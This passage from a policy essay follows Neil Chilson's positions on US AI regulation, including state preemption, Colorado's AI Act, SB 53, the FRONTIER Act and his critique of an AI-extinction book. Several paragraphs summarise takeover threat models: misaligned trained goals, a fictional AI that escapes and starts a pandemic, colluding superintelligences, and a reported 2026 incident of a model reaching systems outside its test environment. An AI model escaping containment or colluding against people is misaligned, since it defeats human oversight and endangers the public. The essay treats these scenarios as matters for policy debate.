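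But the text that the House passed two days after the thread gave general laws less protection than Chilson's side described. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters, lists the exceptions as if a law needed to meet only one. The House joined its main conditions with "and", so to be exempt a law had to have the primary purpose and effect of helping AI deployment and also impose no special requirements or fees on AI. Tort law treats AI like other products, but it wasn't written to speed up AI deployment, so on a literal reading it would not be exempt.

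A court could still have saved it by deciding that tort law doesn't "regulate" AI. Frazier and Thierer point out that judges often presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. The drafters probably did not mean to displace them either. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought the exceptions could reasonably be read as protecting state privacy law, but she told The Markup (*Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*, 2025) that nobody could count on courts to agree. Chilson's conclusion was plausible, but it depended on judges reading a badly drafted clause generously.

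The history of adoption doesn't fully support either side, as Bullock's account of electricity illustrates. American homes first used electricity in the 1880s, cities regulated it from early on, states took over from 1907, and about half of homes had it by 1925. Congress passed the main federal law in 1935. People started using electricity before most of the rules existed, but regulation began long before adoption was complete, and local governments were the first to regulate.

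The moratorium would probably have blocked, for example, a state rule that required companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI chatbot and fined those that didn't. Such a rule applies only to AI, since a company that uses a scripted program has no such duty. Demand Progress and its allies listed chatbot transparency among the protections states would lose.

Chilson answered that the state could rewrite the rule to cover all similar systems. It might require disclosure whenever a customer could reasonably mistake an automated system for a person, whatever software runs it. This follows the FTC's neutral approach and is arguably a better rule, because the deception is the same whether or not the system uses AI. Yet the new version still wouldn't have the primary purpose of promoting AI, so the "and" in the House text could still block it. Attaching a criminal penalty was the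 surer way to save the rule, so a measure meant to lighten regulation would have given states a reason to criminalize conduct they would otherwise have punished with a fine.

Neutral laws are also hard to draft. Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state worried about AI bias in lending should strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" rather than target AI. But the moratorium protected automated decision systems as well as AI, so it could have blocked that law too. The state would have done better to forbid discrimination by any lender using any method.

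### One national rule and decentralized order

The critics' simplest complaint was that Congress would remove state rules and put nothing in their place. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the suspension, cite as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain state taxes without creating a federal substitute, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Bullock replies that these laws were narrow. The airline act stopped states from regulating rates, routes and services, but left them free to zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. Congress also knew the airline business well after regulating it for decades.

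EFF, the digital rights group, objected that the freeze would last even if Congress did nothing for ten years. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, later asked why anyone would restrain the one level of government that seemed able to act. Fortune (2025) described one exception to congressional inaction, a bipartisan bill that Trump was about to sign, but it covered only the sharing of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

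*Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an American Enterprise Institute article which argues that five years would have been better, gives the best answer to this. It says that state activity lets members of Congress avoid hard decisions, so removing it would put pressure on them. That may be true, but a moratorium would also let companies wait, because facing many state laws gives them a reason to accept a federal one. Alvarez notes that the industry had often opposed the federal privacy bills that would have given it a single standard.

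The spillover argument is enough to make Chilson's support for *some* federal preemption consistent with his defense of emergent order. His book warns against central planners who think they can predict a complex system, and letting fifty states try different rules looks like the decentralized discovery he admires. But the order he cares about arises among people and companies, and a national rule that keeps governments out leaves more decisions to them. On this view, a state that effectively writes rules for the whole country is itself a central planner.

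Chilson's support for such a broad ten-year ban was still inconsistent with his own presumption against making laws ahead of experience. Congress would have had to predict that hardly any AI-specific state law would be worth enforcing until 2035. Bullock compares this to dividing authority over electricity between the states and Washington a few years after its invention. Alvarez points out that large language models did not exist ten years earlier. A short term helps because it forces Congress to look again. In January 2026, Chilson signed a coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026) that called for *temporary* preemption while Congress worked on a lasting national approach.

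### Colorado's AI Act

Chilson's main example of a bad state law is Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The law gave AI developers and deployers a duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act*. Deployers also had to run risk-management programs. EFF supported such duties because they would make companies look for problems instead of waiting for an injured person to come forward, which is much the same reason Chilson objects to the law.

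He also mocked the Colorado law's drafting. In a passage that AEI quotes, he noted that calculators and spellcheckers didn't count as AI unless they became "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision." The clause has some logic, because an employer that rejects every applicant whose letter a spellchecker flags is using the spellchecker to decide who gets a job. It also made regulation depend on how a tool is used, as Chilson and Smith wanted. The stronger complaint is that it was unclear what counted as "substantial," and the state's own task force agreed that the term needed clarifying.

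In August 2025 Chilson signed TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025). The signatories asked the state to delay the law from February 2026 to August 2027, warned that it would affect businesses outside Colorado, and said that existing law already protected consumers in most cases. Legislators were considering two bills. One would have repealed the law and restated that existing discrimination and consumer law applied to AI, which is close to Chilson's position. EPIC, a privacy group, said this bill offered no real protection. The other would have kept a person's right to know that a company had used an algorithm in a major decision, get an explanation, and correct false data.

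That second bill points to a weakness in relying on existing law, because harm-based law depends on victims knowing what happened to them. A woman rejected by a landlord's scoring tool may have a good discrimination claim, but she can't bring it if she never learns that the tool exists. A narrow disclosure rule could support the kind of enforcement Chilson prefers while being much less burdensome than a duty to assess every system in advance.

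Colorado's legislature postponed the law, though not for as long as the signatories had asked. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes what followed. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the law, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement entirely. Lawmakers then advanced a bill to replace the act with a narrower one, and Jung, writing on June 22, expected Polis to sign it.

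This supports Chilson's judgment of the law better than it supports the moratorium. Polis himself had called for a federal pause after signing the act. But even after the moratorium failed, Colorado reconsidered its mistake before enforcing the law. Jung replies that lawsuits can attack only one law at a time, and that the Justice Department needed a private company to bring this suit.

Chilson and Smith had warned in March 2025 that other states, including some led by Republicans, were considering laws like Colorado's. They cited an article about Texas by Chris Koopman, the Abundance Institute's founder. Legislators there were debating the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA).

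### What Chilson proposed instead

In their comment for the White House's AI Action Plan, Chilson and Smith proposed much more than a pause. They wanted an executive order for a "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led" national regime. Agencies would say when a state's AI rules made it ineligible for federal money, including BEAD funds, an approach similar to what Cruz tried three months later. Federal contractors would be exempt from state AI rules that hindered their work, and the Justice Department would support private lawsuits arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. The government would also speed up permits for projects in AI-friendly states, "as determined by the Administration". That last idea is hard to reconcile with Chilson's warnings about cronyism, because it lets officials reward the states they like.

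They suggested that Congress create a safe harbor exempting developers of general-purpose models from other state and federal requirements if the developers followed a set of light practices. The safe harbor would at least have put something in place of state law. They also proposed a "right to compute", under which any government limit on the lawful use of computing power would have to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Chilson repeated both ideas in his House testimony and called for the release of more federal data for training AI, which he said would help small companies compete.

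His liability proposal is the most important of these, and it complicates what he said in the May thread. He asked Congress to limit the liability of general-purpose model developers when someone else misuses their models. Chilson and Smith argue that developers can't foresee every use and would cripple their products to avoid lawsuits, so liability should fall on whoever causes the harm most directly. Tort law might have survived the moratorium, but this proposal would have narrowed it. It also departs from Chilson's principle that the cost should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Sometimes that is the developer, who can add one safeguard that protects every user. A general limit would protect the developer even in those cases, before a court had looked at the facts.

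Chilson and Smith considered these proposals urgent because of competition with China. "If we stumble or slow, China is poised to take the lead," they wrote. In *AI at the Crossroads*, a radio interview on Chicago's Morning Answer, Chilson said the race was also about getting AI into health care, education and transportation, and that more than 1,000 state bills could slow this down. His worry about the future is sensible, but he gave little evidence that state AI laws had slowed anyone yet. The delays he and Smith documented were in energy. They reported that two-thirds of federal environmental reviews overran the two-year legal limit, and they wanted new power plants and large users connected to the grid within a year.

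The comment also proposed a federal sandbox, modeled partly on Utah's learning laboratory. A company held back by several agencies' rules would apply to one office. That office would help it negotiate a temporary agreement with each regulator, monitor the results, and recommend permanent changes to agencies and Congress. The sandbox is the most practical application of Chilson's preference for experience over prediction, and it doesn't require displacing any state law. Its weakness is that the same office would monitor the companies and act as their "pro-innovation advocate", which would give it a reason to report that the experiments had gone well.

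## Extinction claims and federal frontier rules, December 2025 to December 2026

Learning from experience works only if people survive their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody would survive a mistake with superintelligent AI. Chilson reviewed the book for the February/March 2026 issue of Reason and rejected both its argument and the ban it proposes.

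### The book's argument

The book is about future machines that would beat every human at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025) sets out its reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Companies want to build such machines, nothing in physics rules them out, and AI that does AI research could speed up the work. So the authors expect someone to succeed eventually, though they don't say when.

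In their view, the danger comes from how developers make AI. Engineers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, instead of writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Training for success also tends to produce something that acts as if it has goals, as a chess program defends its queen because that helps it win. Those goals may not be the ones the developers intended, just as evolution favored humans who survived and reproduced but produced humans who crave ice cream.

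A superintelligence with equally unexpected goals would have little use for people, and it could copy itself and think faster than they do. Developers couldn't find the right safety methods by trial and error, because a method that worked on weak systems might first fail on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

### Chilson's objections

Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, answers that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. He describes the authors as believing that superintelligence is inevitable and will inevitably kill everyone, which slightly overstates their position. Their prediction concerns machines made with anything like current techniques, and they propose a ban because they think people can still stop those machines from being built.

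Kraus also finds the thesis unproven, although he used to work at the Center for AI Policy, whose licensing bill Chilson attacked in 2024. He says nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, or what people would do before it arrived. That is enough to undermine the authors' confidence. (Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI.)

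But governments might have reason to act on a much smaller risk. A 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths. On the other hand, anyone can produce a large number by imagining a large enough disaster, so Chilson is right to ask for evidence that the chance is 1% rather than one in a billion.

Chilson also calls the book's argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Three of the book's chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* that the book has examples that don't quite make sense. Kraus points out that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic.

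During 2026, AI developers disclosed containment failures, including one in which a model reached systems outside its test environment, as Representative Erin Houchin said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). So Chilson's statement that the extinction case rests on thought experiments, "not evidence", is now out of date. The failures are still far from a takeover, and people noticed them, while the least believable part of Sable's story is that nobody notices what it is doing.

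Chilson objects to the authors' definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, which he calls a "linguistic sleight of hand." If intelligence includes steering, every intelligent system tries to shape the world by definition, and the authors have assumed what they need to prove. An economist can understand a market without directing it, he says, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. He says that language models only predict, and that when companies build agents out of them, the parts that set goals, plan and act are conventional software that engineers design and can inspect.

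Chilson is right that a definition can't make a machine dangerous. But the authors also argue that companies will build systems that steer because such systems make money, and that argument doesn't depend on the definition. Chilson's reply relies on a description of agents that is wrong for current systems. The trained model chooses most of the steps, and developers train it on whether it completes whole tasks. The conventional software around it mostly passes the model's choices to other programs.

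In The Federalist's podcast interview *Inside The Complex Policy Battle Over AI* (December 5, 2025), Chilson said that AI systems have no motives or initiative and that there was no clear path to autonomy "right now". But a model doesn't need human-like motives to get past its limits. The evidence from 2026 weakens this objection more than any of his others.

He also draws on his ideas about emergent order. Markets predict and steer, and they have made people richer even though nobody fully understands them. Farmers grew food for thousands of years without knowing biochemistry. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to it, some of which no amount of computing power can predict accurately.

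This is a good reply to the idea of an all-powerful planner. Kraus also suggests that billions of people and other AI agents might hold a superintelligence back, though Yudkowsky and Soares think the agents could collude. But an AI wouldn't need to forecast the economy to release a virus. Markets serve people because people do the buying and selling, and nothing similar ties a machine to human wants. If complex systems are hard to control, the models that developers grow may be too, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's point.

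Chilson's last objection is to what the ban would require. According to his review in Reason, the book proposes that governments monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, and make AI research a crime. An international coalition would destroy rogue data centers, by airstrike if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. He calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

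Nothing in 2026 weakened this objection. Governments could abuse such powers, and an airstrike could start a war, even if the authors are right about AI. Someone who thought extinction nearly certain might accept those risks, but few people believe that. However, the objection applies only to drastic measures. Chilson himself asks for "thoughtful governance" of cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption, but does not mention loss of control.

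### Money and motives

Chilson also criticizes the movement behind the book. He says Yudkowsky's ideas became influential among "tech philanthropists" because Yudkowsky's online following overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. In his view, claims that extinction is certain make people more willing to give governments and big companies control over AI, and could invite terrorism. He acknowledges that the authors warn in a footnote that violence wouldn't work.

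Chilson and Thierer (2026) were harsher on Anthropic, writing in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that no company had done more to "whip up a panic" about frontier models. They quoted David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that favors it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a post on X that August to defend the company's approach to regulation and to communicating about risk. Kahn adds that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules.

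That reply addresses the cost of regulation better than it addresses Anthropic's motives. But Chilson and Thierer also suggest that a government order taking Anthropic's newest models off the market might have advanced the company's strategy. If they can treat both rules that help Anthropic and orders that hurt it as support for their accusation, it is hard to see what would count against the accusation.

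Chilson's side has interests too. The International Center for Law & Economics lists the Charles Koch Institute among his former employers, and the Abundance Institute's current donors are unclear. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the main legal argument against state AI laws to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which made it in September 2025. But Chilson and Smith had proposed lawsuits on similar grounds that March, so the firm was not the only source of the idea. Funding helps explain which arguments get attention on either side, but it doesn't show which are correct.

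### The December 2025 order

That legal argument became part of federal policy on December 11, 2025, when Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which she did on January 9, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. It also directed federal departments to restrict some grants to states, which the Center for American Progress thought could total billions of dollars. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The order left state laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI alone, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*.

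An executive order directs the federal government and can't cancel a state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president that power over state AI laws. To displace a state law, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid regulation under a power that Congress has granted, or a court ruling. Until then, the state can keep enforcing its law. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) predicted that the administration's legal theories would meet significant obstacles in court.

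The order also asked the FTC to explain how its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". Chilson admires the FTC's deception test, but it normally applies to what businesses tell consumers, and a judge might doubt that it overrides a state law.

Chilson told Reason (2025) that the order was less polarizing and "legally more watertight" than a leaked draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "largely toothless". Both can be right, because an order that only instructs federal officials is hard to challenge but changes little by itself. The order mattered more once the task force had a case to join, as it did in Colorado.

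The order still fell short of what Chilson wanted. In the Federalist interview, six days before Trump signed the order, he said setting a national AI standard was "Congress's job". He also said most of the more than 1,000 state bills that year were "not problematic". Congress had just declined to put preemption in the annual defense bill, which Chilson thought was the wrong place for it because that bill depends on consensus.

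In March 2026 the White House published a four-page outline of the law it wanted. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) defended the outline against critics who called it empty. He compared it to a "term sheet", which lists what one side wants at the start of a business negotiation.

### California and New York

By then California had a frontier model law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. According to the California State Assembly analysis, catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

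Chilson discussed the bill before its final passage in *More on SB 53*, a post on his newsletter. He thought it less burdensome than SB 1047 because it didn't tell companies how to build models, but he wanted several changes. The bill required developers to update their reports when they released a "substantially modified" model, but didn't say whether this applied when someone else modified an open-weight model. One extra sentence would have fixed this. He also feared that employees could use the whistleblower rules to delay layoffs with hardly any evidence, though he noted that he is not a labor lawyer.

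His best point was about the revenue threshold. The full duties applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. He wrote that a powerful model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He accepted the practical case for sparing small companies, which he had wanted to protect from SB 1047. He also said a large company could escape the duties by customizing someone else's model. A reader quoted a clause in reply that counts the original training run toward the total, so this may not work.

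Chilson would have opposed the bill even if it had been better drafted, because he thought the risks were small and the bill's costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) made the opposite complaint, that "mere transparency is insufficient".

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in a form stricter than California's SB 53. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model if its own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacement text that closely copied SB 53. She signed the act on December 19, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group,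 welcomed it as largely aligned with California's law. This supports Chilson's claim that California ends up writing rules for other states. But it weakens his argument about a patchwork of state laws, because similar laws are easier to comply with than conflicting ones.

### The FDA comparison and the June shutdown

In 2026 the Trump administration, which had promised to deregulate, proposed licensing advanced AI models. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), attitudes in Washington changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said the government was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", like drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The White House soon backed away from the idea.

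Chilson's newsletter responded with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. It describes how the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts estimate that thousands of people die each year because of delays to such drugs. It argues that officials are too cautious because they are seldom blamed for these unseen deaths. Delaying a general-purpose model could do even more damage, since it would hold back many fields at once.

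The essay also says that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. That comparison is misleading because the figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials. A short review of each model would take much less time. The analogy also leaves out harm to strangers, since a bad drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, but an attacker can use a model against people who never chose to use it.

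The essay accepts voluntary testing, standards, information-sharing and early access for people who defend computer systems. In early June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On June 12 the government went much further, using export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. Two days later Chilson and Thierer called this worse than an FDA for AI, because officials had acted without published standards or a public explanation. Londoño (2026) made a similar argument in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the shutdown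 had lasted weeks.

Chilson and Thierer then asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilians in charge. Chilson thinks rules should wait for harm, and he had also argued against unlimited official discretion. The request suggests that he considers a predictable rule written in advance less bad than such discretion.

### The Great American AI Act

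Ten days before that post, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and reports on their frontier models' risks and to hire licensed outside auditors to check their compliance. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) write in *US Federal* that it also includes incident reporting, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

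The draft fits Chilson's spillover argument much better than the 2025 moratorium did. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would largely let states regulate how people deploy and use AI, while the federal government would regulate model training, which affects every state at once.

In exchange, Chilson would have to accept duties that apply before anyone is hurt, including much of what he criticized in SB 53. The audits may be the hardest for him to accept. If large developers must hire government-approved auditors, officials decide who can sell them that service, and he has warned about cronyism in such arrangements. But the draft would not require a government license to release a model.

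In their June 14 post, Chilson and Thierer call for a federal framework but don't mention the draft. On June 30 Chilson (2026) testified to a House subcommittee about other bills, including a draft Open-Source AI Leadership Act. His support for preemption and dislike of SB 53 don't show whether he would accept the bargain.

More than 130 organizations, including consumer and labor groups, asked Congress to reject the draft preemption bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Jung, of the free-market group TechFreedom, thought preemption would need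 a bipartisan compromise even if the president, Congress and the courts all took part.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which differs from SB 53 on two points Chilson had disliked. One sponsor said it bases coverage on AI research and development spending, which answers Chilson's complaint about counting all of a company's revenue. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which the group considered a serious defect.

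Chilson would like other changes less. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill creates an emergency power to shut models down. It also permanently preempts state laws, and Mowshowitz objects that nobody else could enforce the act if the responsible federal official chose not to.

### The slowdown calls and the elections

Pressure for stronger measures grew over the summer. According to Clark, about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* that Trump opposed the idea and wanted to stay ahead of China. Others went further and demanded a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home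 in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) argued from a free-market position that such demands come from an aversion to the risk and disruption that accompany economic dynamism.

In June Chilson and Thierer predicted that Anthropic would propose government licensing to replace the export controls. They noted that days before the shutdown the company had urged governments to prevent or discourage the release of any model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. That makes the prediction plausible, but it doesn't prove their account of the motive, because people who believe the danger is real would ask for much the same powers as people who want to keep out competitors.

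Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Trahan will then be in the majority and have less reason to offer preemption in exchange for House Republicans' votes. But Trump can still veto a bill, and he has demanded a single federal standard.
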